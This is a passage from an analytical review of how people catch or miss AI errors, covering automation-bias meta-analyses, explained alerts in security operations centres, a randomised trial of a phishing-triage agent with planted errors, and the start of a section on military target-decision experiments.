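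In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone, here by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two alone, here by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second figure.

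In the new analysis, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone, which seems to contradict the earlier analysis. Explanations could have produced these gains without helping people spot errors. The gains were also larger where the AI was stronger than the people, so an explanation could have helped by making them follow the AI more, as Bansal's results would predict. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They excluded simple classifiers, so the new result provides little evidence about random forests. Generative systems can give explanations in sentences and cite documents, which may be easier to check than a list of scores.

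Results on both measures were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This agrees with the 2026 experiment in which people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments of this type, too few to draw a conclusion.

### From paid volunteers to trained analysts

Someone paid $2.50 to price apartments has little reason to look for a model's mistakes, and the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this affects the results. Many of the studies it collected that found automation bias used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker automation bias or none. The number of studies was small, but the 2026 meta-analysis also found that such online workers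 gained less from AI than other participants did, though the 2024 one found no significant difference between types of participant.

Low motivation can't explain everything, since Bansal's participants accepted more wrong advice even though a bonus depended on their accuracy. Expertise doesn't fully protect people either, since wrong suggestions from an AI have made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Trained people can also rely on AI too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, highlights experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in which the main problem was algorithm aversion.

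Analysts also work under conditions that make errors harder to notice than in the laboratory. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal's study and 25% of the meals in Buçinca's. Bansal's participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right. An intelligence analyst may wait months to find out, or never find out, and someone sorting network alerts may see hundreds of correct dismissals before a wrong one.

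Explanations can make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. This finding is the most likely to carry over to security analysis because it has appeared with several tasks and kinds of explanation. It is less certain that merely seeing a model's workings does harm, because the evidence comes from one research team and two or three unusual apartments. An analyst who knows a subject well may also spot an oddity that a layperson would miss. None of the three main experiments used a Bayesian network or a random forest, so an agency would need to plant known errors in its own system and count how many its analysts catch.

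## Explained alerts in security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres face the problem from the laboratory experiments every day. First-line analysts sort incoming alerts, closing those that look harmless and passing the rest to more experienced colleagues. At 15 minutes an alert, one analyst gets through 32 in an eight-hour shift. According to a survey by Ndichu and colleagues, when far more arrive, analysts suppress whole types of alert, skim the queue by severity, and rely on the severity scores their tools assign. All of these can leave gaps for a skilled attacker. The survey covers 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, but only a few report results from working centres.

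### One alert, from classifier to decision

Suppose an analyst receives an alert about a machine inside the company. A random forest has classified the machine's traffic, and 92% of the trees voted that it was probing other machines, as an intruder does when looking for a way to spread. On average, 4% of the trees vote this way. The analyst's screen shows SHAP scores, which give each traffic feature's contribution to the difference.

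| Feature | This machine | Typical machine | SHAP score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines contacted in one minute | 240 | 3 | +41 |
| Share of connections refused | 88% | 2% | +22 |
| Average length of a connection | 0.02 seconds | 5 seconds | +19 |
| Time of day | 2:10 | Office hours | +8 |
| Traffic stays inside the company | Yes | Yes | −2 |

The analyst can check each line against the traffic logs, and each is correct. The machine did contact 240 others in a minute, and most refused the connection. This pattern could come from an intruder mapping the network or from a vulnerability scanner, a program the company's own security team uses to look for weak points, and the forest has no feature that distinguishes the two.

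The analyst then looks the machine up in the asset database, which records what each computer is for. The machine is the security team's scanner, with a scan scheduled for 2:00 every Tuesday, so the analyst closes the alert. If the database had listed a printer, the same SHAP scores would have been a good reason to wake a colleague. An intruder's scan and an approved one are about equally likely to produce this traffic, a likelihood ratio of about 1 in the terms of the CIA's warning trials, so almost all the evidence that distinguishes them is in the database.

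How sure the analyst needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate the probability of an attack at which an analyst should pass an alert on:

cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for passing on an alert is a 1 in 11 chance that it is real, or about 9%. The researchers tested this rule with a random forest and a logistic regression on a public network traffic dataset, after adjusting the models' scores to match how often such alerts are real. Simulated analysts who passed on only alerts scored at 70% or more missed many more attacks than those who followed the rule. Because the simulated analysts followed fixed thresholds, the test does not show how real analysts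 respond to a confidence score.

### A faithful explanation of a false alarm

The SHAP scores for the scanner describe the forest correctly, but they make a false alarm look justified. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, report the same problem with their own system. PROVEX explains alerts from KAIROS, an intrusion detector built on a neural network. KAIROS reads a computer's record of events, such as one program starting another, and predicts the type of each event from its context. It raises an alert when the same programs or files appear in many events that it predicted badly. PROVEX then identifies the events that contributed most to the alert.

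The researchers tested PROVEX on a recorded attack in which a web server started a command shell, a program that carries out typed instructions. PROVEX ranked this event highest. When the researchers deleted it from the data, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting either of two low-ranked events lowered the score by 3% or less, and the alert remained. The explanation had therefore identified the event that the KAIROS alert depended on.

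After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some rare but harmless events, such as a maintenance program doing something atypical. PROVEX correctly highlighted the unusual events behind these alerts. Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that "if the model is wrong, the explanation might justify a false positive." They argue that the explanation could still help, because an analyst who sees that an alert depends on a maintenance job may recognise the mistake.

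Either reaction is plausible, and the researchers did not run a formal user study to find out which is more common. KAIROS is not a tree-based model, but a random forest would have the same problem. Deleting events shows whether an explanation matches the model, not whether the model is right about the attack. To judge whether the model is right, the analyst needs information it lacks, such as the maintenance schedule or the purpose of a machine.

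### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Analysts often have that information but do not use it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases based on real alerts from their own centre, which serves a company in the German-speaking countries. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and to write down why. They had their usual tools, including the asset database, but no advice from an AI. The alerts came from the centre's ordinary detection rules.

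| Case | Correct answer | Analysts who decided correctly | Analysts who also gave a correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a firewall rule | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
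| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but they made the right decision for a correct reason in only 22 (31%), although the last column adds up to 23.

The analysts' 83% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who called every alert a false alarm would have scored 67%. The paper also scores the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy was 75%.

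Four of the study's six cases were false alarms, so it did include wrong outputs. Moosmann and colleagues do not report an error detection rate, but their table shows that the analysts recognised 41 of the 48 false alarms they saw, or 85%. They also recognised 19 of the 24 real threats, or 79%. These figures measure how well people check an alarm system that gives no explanations, so they could serve as a baseline for testing one that does.

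Wrong reasons can lead to the wrong decision next time. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, some because it felt normal, but only one explained why it was harmless. An analyst who goes by that feeling might also dismiss traffic from an intruder using a developer's machine. Another analyst justified a decision by writing "action was prevented, it is OK," but a blocked connection to an attacker's server suggests the machine is already infected.

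Many of the analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The best performers combined these two sources. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better reasons, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

The analysts had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The marking was also strict. For the malicious script, analysts got no credit for answering that the security software had recognised it as malicious, because that answer would fit any alert from the software. Still, analysts are supposed to catch a model's mistakes by comparing its reasons with their own, and these analysts often had no clear reasons to compare.

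### Showing fewer features

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested SHAP scores from XGBoost, a boosted decision tree model. Of the studies here that tested people, this one is the most relevant to random forests. Its 13 participants were not security analysts, and 12 of them had never used an intrusion detection system. They sorted alerts into six classes, including benign traffic, probing and password guessing. The screen showed evidence for and against each class, along with typical values from past alerts, but did not recommend an answer.

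ContextBuddy chooses which groups of features to show. It learned by imitating simulated analysts, which were software agents trained to investigate alerts. Participants classified four alerts with every feature visible and four with only ContextBuddy's selection, in an order that varied between participants. They then classified four more while free to switch between the two views. In each set, the classifier had got two alerts right and two wrong.

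| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy when the classifier caught an attack | 84.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it correctly raised no alarm | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it raised a false alarm | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy when it missed an attack | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

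Accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points with ContextBuddy's selection. Participants reported using the explanations about equally in all three conditions, so they seem to have had the SHAP scores in each. The gain is therefore evidence for showing fewer features rather than for adding explanations. It fits the idea that people who saw the workings of the apartment-pricing model had information overload. The last condition may have gone worse partly because it always came at the end of a long session.

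Unlike most such studies, this one reports results separately for the classifier's errors. Across both kinds of error, participants answered correctly in 11 of 26 cases (42%) with all the features and 19 of 26 (73%) with the selection. Most of the improvement came from the false alarms. Nobody classified these correctly with all the features, but seven of the 13 participants did with the selection.

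When ContextBuddy classified the alerts by itself, it got one of the three false alarms and all three missed attacks right. Some of those seven people may therefore have been following better evidence rather than rejecting bad evidence from the machine. This is still useful to analysts, but it does not show that people can recognise a misleading explanation.

### Four styles of explanation

Explanations can also come as sentences or as answers to "what if" questions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The AI's recommendations came from a fixed template based on a language model, so the system was closer to a language-model assistant than to a random forest.

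The first style was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and the second was a short written reason. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have to be different for the AI to change its recommendation. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and gave the written reason on request.

| | Confidence bar | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
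| Average time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The difference in accuracy between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was not statistically significant, but both did better than the other two. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically.

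The paper does not report how often the AI was wrong, so the higher accuracy could have come entirely from people following good advice more often. It describes the hybrid's changed decisions as "justified" but does not report how many corrected a wrong answer. The study did not measure error detection. Its "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about trust, which cannot show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the paper's design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

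Counterfactuals can make checking easier if they involve something the analyst can look up. In one example from the study, an alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. An analyst can check whether the address belongs on that list. For the scanner, however, the counterfactual might be that the machine would not have triggered an alert if it had contacted fewer than 20 others. This helps no more than the SHAP scores, because the analyst still does not learn whose machine it is.

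### Whether to review every alert

However good the explanations are, a centre may not have enough staff to read them all. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use a mathematical model to argue that reviewing every flagged alert is not the best policy, even when there is time to do it. In their model, reviewers read a random share of the alerts, and software acts automatically on the rest, for example by blocking a connection. Reviewers approve action on 90% of the real attacks they see and 5% of the false alarms. If they read a share r of the alerts, the results are:

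- Attacks stopped = attacks flagged × (0.90 × r + 1 − r)
- Harmless events blocked = false alarms × (0.05 × r + 1 − r)

Suppose the software flags 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are false alarms. The only different assumption in the last two columns is that unread alerts wait in a queue and nobody acts on them.

| Share reviewed | Attacks stopped, unread alerts blocked | Harmless events blocked, unread alerts blocked | Attacks stopped, unread alerts wait | Harmless events blocked, unread alerts wait |
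|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 98 | 729 | 18 | 9 |
| 60% | 94 | 387 | 54 | 27 |
| 100% | 90 | 45 | 90 | 45 |

With automatic blocking, reviewers can only cancel actions, and they sometimes cancel correct ones. More review therefore reduces action against harmless events but lets more attacks through. In the paper's simulation, increasing the share reviewed from 12% to 100% lowers the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5% and the share of harmless events that lead to action from 12.6% to 0.7%.

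Aljumaily and colleagues' two equations do not support their conclusion that the best share of alerts to review lies between none and all. In the example, each additional 100 alerts reviewed lets one more attack through and spares 85.5 harmless events from being blocked, no matter how many alerts have already been reviewed. The centre should therefore review nothing if missing an attack is worse than 85.5 needless blocks, and everything if it is less bad. A share in between would be best if, for instance, reviewers became less accurate as their workload grew, but the researchers leave fatigue to future work.

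The argument also depends on automatic blocking. If unread alerts wait instead, as in the last two columns, reviewing more of them always stops more attacks.

Which alerts people should read first also depends on what happens to the unread ones. Aljumaily and colleagues expect that starting with the highest-scoring alerts would generally improve the results. Suppose reviewers have time for 600 alerts, and the 600 with the highest scores include 90 of the attacks. If unread alerts wait, reading these stops 81 attacks, compared with 54 for a random 600. But if the software blocks the events behind unread alerts, reading the highest-scoring 600 stops 91 attacks and blocks about 416 harmless events. A random 600 would stop more attacks and block fewer harmless events. With automatic blocking, reviewers should therefore start with the alerts most likely to be false.

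No part of the model has been tested on real alerts or real analysts, and the researchers describe their figures as illustrative. The 90% may be optimistic, since Moosmann's analysts recognised 79% of the real threats, although there were only two of them. Explanations would affect the results by changing the two reviewer rates. The 5% would rise if explanations made false alarms look justified, but it might fall if they drew attention to something analysts could check.

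### Why analysts leave the tools unused

Explanations can only help analysts who use the model. For *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) interviewed six security analysts, six data scientists and three managers at a large international financial company. The company had its own AI tools for cyber defence, but an informal staff poll suggested that few people used them.

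Analysts wanted help, and one described scrolling through so many events that it was easy to miss something. But they had often played no part in building the models. One said the data scientists had announced a finished model without explaining its purpose or how analysts should work with it, and called it "a very far project from us." Cooperation was also harder because some analysts worked evening and night shifts and few had time to spare from their regular work.

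Bad experiences had also damaged trust. Some models produced so many false alarms that the company dropped them, sometimes after long development. A data scientist said that after one poor model, the analysts had "lost a lot of confidence in us" and the next one would need to be really good.

Interview participants said that SHAP plots, which explain a model's output, could be too complex and take analysts too long to interpret. One analyst, who found the models confusing, preferred to read the logs directly and was "pretty sure" that AI would not find the problems that stood out in them. The interviews did not compare the analyst's results with the model's, so it is unclear whether this was algorithm aversion or sound judgement.

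Slavova and Zhauniarovich suggest simpler displays, like one tested with fraud analysts that showed only the six most important features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. They also recommend training for both sides. A data scientist said that analysts who understood a model were less annoyed by a sudden rise in alerts because they could work out the likely cause. Some analysts also feared that AI would take their jobs, a fear that better explanations would not change.

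The study covers one company, and four of the six analysts had used machine-learning tools or helped to develop them, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. But it does reveal a practical obstacle to correcting models, since developers do not hear about a model's mistakes when analysts quietly ignore it. The data scientists held regular meetings to ask how the models were performing, but analysts rarely spoke up in them and were more honest in casual conversation. One data scientist suspected that analysts were afraid to admit they were not using all the models.

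## A randomised trial of phishing triage with a fallible AI agent

Phishing emails are designed to trick people into revealing passwords, opening malicious files or sending money. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and analysts then decide which are real attacks. Microsoft estimates that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless. The company sells an AI agent that sorts these reports, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes its own trial of the agent. The trial mainly aimed to measure productivity, but the researchers also planted errors in the agent's output. Readers can therefore calculate how often professional analysts caught the errors, which few studies of explained alerts allow.

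The agent is a language model that examines an email's text, links and attachments, classifies the email as malicious or harmless, and writes a short reason. In one example, the reason it gave for a malicious verdict was that the email was a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign, with a link to a suspicious domain. An analyst can check a claim like that. But the reason is generated text, whereas SHAP scores for a network alert are calculated from the classifier itself, so the reason may sound right without describing what produced the verdict.

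### Twenty-five emails with two planted errors

The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so the researchers had to introduce mistakes. To create a missed attack, they changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached the reason from a similar harmless email. They created false alarms in the same way, and avoided reasons that obviously contradicted the email.

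Each of the 167 external security analysts classified 25 emails, using a folder of evidence for each one.

| Emails | Number | Agent's verdict | Position in the sorted queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | Malicious | 1–5 |
| Harmless | 1 | Malicious (planted false alarm) | 1–5 |
| Harmless | 19 | Harmless | 6–25 |
| Malicious | 1 | Harmless (planted missed attack) | 6–25 |

The agent therefore flagged four of the five attacks and one email that was not an attack. Its precision and recall were both 80%, which Bono considers close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

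The researchers randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- **Control (52 people):** the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Silent (59 people):** the emails came in the sorted order, but the analysts did not know that an AI had sorted them.
- **Informed (56 people):** the emails came in the sorted order, with the agent's verdict on the screen and its reason in a text file. These analysts also learned that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

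Comparing the silent group with the control group shows the effect of sorting, and comparing the informed group with the silent group shows the effect of adding verdicts and reasons.

Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay, from $35 to $85, depended on points and speed. Copying the agent's every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 points in almost no time, more than the average of about 33 for the informed analysts and about 29 for the control group. Analysts therefore had a strong incentive to copy the agent, unlike the participants in Bansal's experiment, who could not earn their bonus that way.

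### What analysts did with the agent's mistakes

The trial's results for each type of email imply the following shares of correct decisions.

| What the agent did | Informed analysts correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a real attack | 88% | 82% |
| Classified a harmless email as harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Raised a false alarm | 46% | 52% |
| Missed an attack | 54% | 83% |

When the agent missed an attack, about 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed it too, compared with about 9 of the 52 people in the control group, who saw no verdict. The evidence was enough for most of the control group, so this looks like automation bias. Across both kinds of planted error, the informed analysts detected 50% of the agent's errors, while the control group classified 67% of the same emails correctly.

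Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they accepted its false alarms about as often as the control group made the same mistake. But more than half of them accepted the false alarm. The estimate is also imprecise, because each person saw only one false alarm. The informed analysts could have been from about 13 percentage points less likely to 24 points more likely than the control group to make this mistake.

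Relying on the agent's "harmless" verdicts reduced false alarms but let more attacks through. For every 25 emails, the informed analysts wrongly flagged about four fewer of the 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, and missed about 0.3 more attacks. They avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. That tradeoff is good under the trial's scoring, which counted an attack as much as four harmless emails, but bad for a company that considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

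The planted errors may differ from real ones. They were added to emails that the agent had originally classified correctly, and the control group found the attacks with planted errors no harder than the other attacks. Attacks that the agent really misses are probably more deceptive, so analysts may miss more of them too. The borrowed reasons could also have been more or less convincing than real ones. A real mistaken reason might contain a detail that reveals the mistake, but it might also fit the email better because the agent wrote it for that email.

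Bono does not report how the silent group handled the agent's mistakes. If about 17% of that group missed the planted attack, as in the control group, then the verdicts and reasons would have caused the informed group's higher miss rate. If about 46% missed it, as in the informed group, the sorting would have caused it, perhaps because analysts relaxed after the suspicious emails at the front of the queue. The same breakdown for the planted false alarm would show whether the advice affected that decision.

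Even with those figures, readers could not tell whether the written reasons helped or harmed, because no group saw verdicts without reasons. The paper also does not report how many people opened the text file. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners' views on language models, proposes an experiment that would help. The experiment would compare senior and junior analysts under time pressure while varying the model's reasoning, its citations and the confidence it displays.

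The finding about missed attacks may well apply to a random forest too, since analysts can defer to a "harmless" label whatever model produces it. The trial offers no evidence about whether SHAP scores or a visible Bayesian network would have helped analysts more than the written reasons did.

### Where the headline gains came from

Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced the agent's general release with three figures from the trial, all of which need qualification: the agent had "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", improved accuracy by 77%, and led analysts to spend 53% more time on real threats.

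The trial's figure of 6.5 is the number of attacks found per minute of analysts' time, not the total found. When analysts read all 25 emails, the informed group found an average of 4.06 of the five attacks and the control group found 4.11.

The figure of 6.5 also depends on the product's usual practice, in which the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless and analysts read only the rest. In the trial, participants read every email. Bono estimated the effect of the usual practice by combining the informed analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the agent's classifications of the others, assuming that the agent made no mistakes. Much of the gain follows arithmetically from removing the harmless emails. About one in 8.5 of the original emails was malicious, but if a perfect agent removes the harmless ones, every email an analyst reads is malicious.

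Bono used the silent group to separate the sources of the gain, and attributed 83% of it to analysts no longer reading the emails that the agent closed and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. With the 80% agent and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious, the overall gain fell from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

The 77% is an improvement in the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

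F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The control group's average score was 0.53. With a perfect agent and automatic closing, the informed analysts' score was 0.93, while the agent alone would have scored 1. The analysts could not raise a false alarm, because they would see only real attacks, but they dismissed 12% of those. With the 80% agent, they scored 0.77, and the agent alone would have scored 0.80. These results fit the meta-analyses, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

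Informed analysts spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper gives these figures in seconds, surely by mistake, since nobody could examine a folder of evidence that quickly.) They spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 2.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The order of the emails may explain some of the extra time spent on malicious ones, because most of these were at the front of the informed group's queue and people often work slowly when they start an unfamiliar task. The silent group's times would show how much of the difference came from the order, but Bono does not report them.

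### Attacks that no analyst sees

Automatic closing saves most of the time, but it also means that no human checks the agent's most dangerous mistakes. The table applies the trial's percentages to 1,000 reported emails, of which 200 are attacks. The agent flags 160 of the attacks and 40 harmless emails, and classifies the other 800 emails as harmless.

| | Control analysts read everything | Informed analysts read everything | Informed analysts read only flagged emails | Agent alone |
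|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails people read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Attacks caught | 164 | 162 | 141 | 160 |
| Attacks missed | 36 | 38 | 59 | 40 |
| False alarms | 285 | 128 | 22 | 40 |

Under the product's usual practice (the third column of figures), 59 attacks get through. Analysts see and dismiss 19 of these. The agent closes the other 40, so no analyst sees them. If analysts had read those 40, they would have caught about 22 if they knew the agent's verdicts and about 33 if they did not.

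Analysts in the trial caught more than half of the attacks that the agent missed. This makes it hard to accept Bono's argument that analysts gain little by reading the emails the agent classified as harmless, since they tend to agree with it anyway.

Saving analysts' time is a better argument for automatic closing. For each attack they found, informed analysts would read about 37 of the 800 emails, which takes just over an hour, and raise about five false alarms. If only 10% of reported emails were attacks and the agent were as accurate as before, finding each attack would take about 2.5 hours. Some companies would spend that long to stop a serious attack, while others would get more from using the time elsewhere.

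The paper also reports that automatic closing with the 80% agent made no statistically significant difference to recall. Average recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group, and the estimated loss was 4 percentage points after adjusting for analysts' experience. This doesn't show that recall was unchanged, since the estimated loss is larger than the 3 points in either direction that Bono had suggested as an acceptable margin.

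Automatic closing could also distort what the agent learns. According to Microsoft, analysts can correct a verdict and save the correction as a lesson for similar emails. If analysts mostly see flagged emails, most of their corrections will change a verdict to harmless. Over time, this could make the agent miss more attacks, although the trial did not test for that effect.

Closed cases remain on record, and analysts can review them. Microsoft's documentation for the extended version of the agent describes the same practice for some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, though analysts cannot yet teach the agent about those alerts.

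A centre could ask analysts to read a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdicts. A 5% sample of the 800 would contain 40 emails, about two of them attacks, and would take about an hour and a half to read. Over several weeks, this would give a rough estimate of how many attacks the agent misses. Hiding the verdicts matters because the control group caught 83% of the planted missed attacks, while the informed group caught 54%. A second analyst would need to check the results, since the control group also wrongly flagged about a third of harmless emails.

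Developers can also make the agent less likely to close a case. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instructs a different triage agent to close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert's content contains no sign of an attacker. Failing to find related threats is not enough. Instructions like these should turn some missed attacks into false alarms, which analysts have a chance to correct.

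*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, describes an analyst correcting a false alarm. A computer had contacted a harmless website that malware also sometimes uses. The alert linked to background information about one such piece of malware, and the assistant treated that information as evidence about the computer. The analyst closed the case as harmless.

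This was one of seven cases in which the assistant and the analyst gave opposite verdicts, and the only one in which the assistant was clearly wrong. In all seven, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "harmless", so no analyst caught an attack that the assistant had called harmless. Either the assistant missed no attacks or the analysts missed the same ones, and comparing their verdicts cannot show which.

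### Faster investigations and wrong advice

Other studies have found large benefits from AI assistance without testing how analysts respond to its mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with experience in security operations or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts either manually or with an AI tool from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins.

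The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives these results.

| | With Dropzone AI | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion on the storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Correct conclusion on the login alert | 85% | 63% |
| Fall in completeness from the first alert to the second | 16% | 29% |

People with the tool were also 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert. The alliance attributes the fall in completeness to fatigue, but the login alert may have been harder to investigate fully.

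The study's measures don't show what people did when the AI was wrong. If the tool reached the right conclusion on both alerts, someone who simply copied it would have scored 100%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) takes the two groups' similar confidence ratings as evidence against over-reliance, but people can rely completely on a tool without feeling more confident than others. Dropzone AI supported the project, though the alliance reports that the company had no influence on the content.

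A much smaller experiment did find signs of over-reliance. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave the same security tasks to 21 master's students with backgrounds in the field. Eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The models seemed to help on easy tasks. For example, 88% of the assisted students recognised that one email was legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students.

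The assisted students were less reliable on a hard task that involved matching defences to threats. They often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) to defend against attacks that exploit unknown software flaws. Spare systems help a company keep working after a failure but give little protection against such attacks. Several students also wrongly answered a question whose correct answer was sharing threat information.

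Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that the students sometimes followed incorrect suggestions. This is plausible, but Pekaric and colleagues do not report the models' suggestions, so some of the mistakes may have been the students' own. Each group had about ten people, so differences in ability could also explain part of the result.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, provide better evidence because they recorded the conversations. Their participants were not professional analysts, and used a language model to help classify emails (34 people) or network traffic (24 people). The models were Llama 2 and GPT-4, both far weaker than those available in late 2026.

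| What people did | Email cases | Network cases |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

Advice improved more answers than it made worse. But the AI was wrong in only about six of the 48 network sessions, so the five answers made worse may account for most of its clear mistakes. In the email task, people were more likely to follow advice when the AI sounded certain, even if it was wrong. A security centre could therefore reduce errors with the same model by making it sound less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

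### Time spent checking AI output

Practitioners also report that checking takes time. In May 2026, the professional association ISC2 surveyed 856 security workers who use AI in their jobs (*Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, 2026). Of these, 63% said they had spent more time over the past year reviewing or validating AI output, and 65% said the same of deciding when to trust or act on it. Nearly nine in ten worked at organisations where AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes.

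In the survey, 74% of people whose stress had increased because of AI reported spending extra time validating its output, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. This suggests that estimates of the time AI saves should include the time people spend checking its work. However, the percentages do not show how many hours the checking took, and respondents did not have to prove that their checks caught anything. The survey also covered many kinds of security work besides alert triage.

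Checking is also harder when people do not know how the AI reached its answer. Of the respondents, 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how it was produced. Half said their organisation ultimately held human decision-makers accountable when an AI-recommended action turned out to be wrong. It is unclear which person would be accountable if an agent wrongly closed an email before any analyst saw it.

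## Experiments on military target decisions

Armed forces use AI tools to find and prioritise targets, and an officer who approves a mistaken recommendation may kill civilians. Microsoft planted errors in its phishing agent's verdicts, but researchers can't do the same in real strikes, so they test people on simulated decisions. Most of these experiments give participants a recommendation without reasons, so they show how participants respond to a machine's advice but not whether they can find a fault in its reasoning.

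### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds:

1. The person has 10 or 7 seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft.
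2. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommends an answer. A short note describes this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.
3. The person keeps the first answer or changes it.

The researchers randomized who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

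Recording the first answer makes it possible to tell automation bias from algorithm aversion.

| First answer | Advice | If the person changes the answer | If the person keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Automation bias | Error caught |
| Wrong | Right | Useful correction accepted | Algorithm aversion |

If the advice matches the first answer, the round reveals neither.

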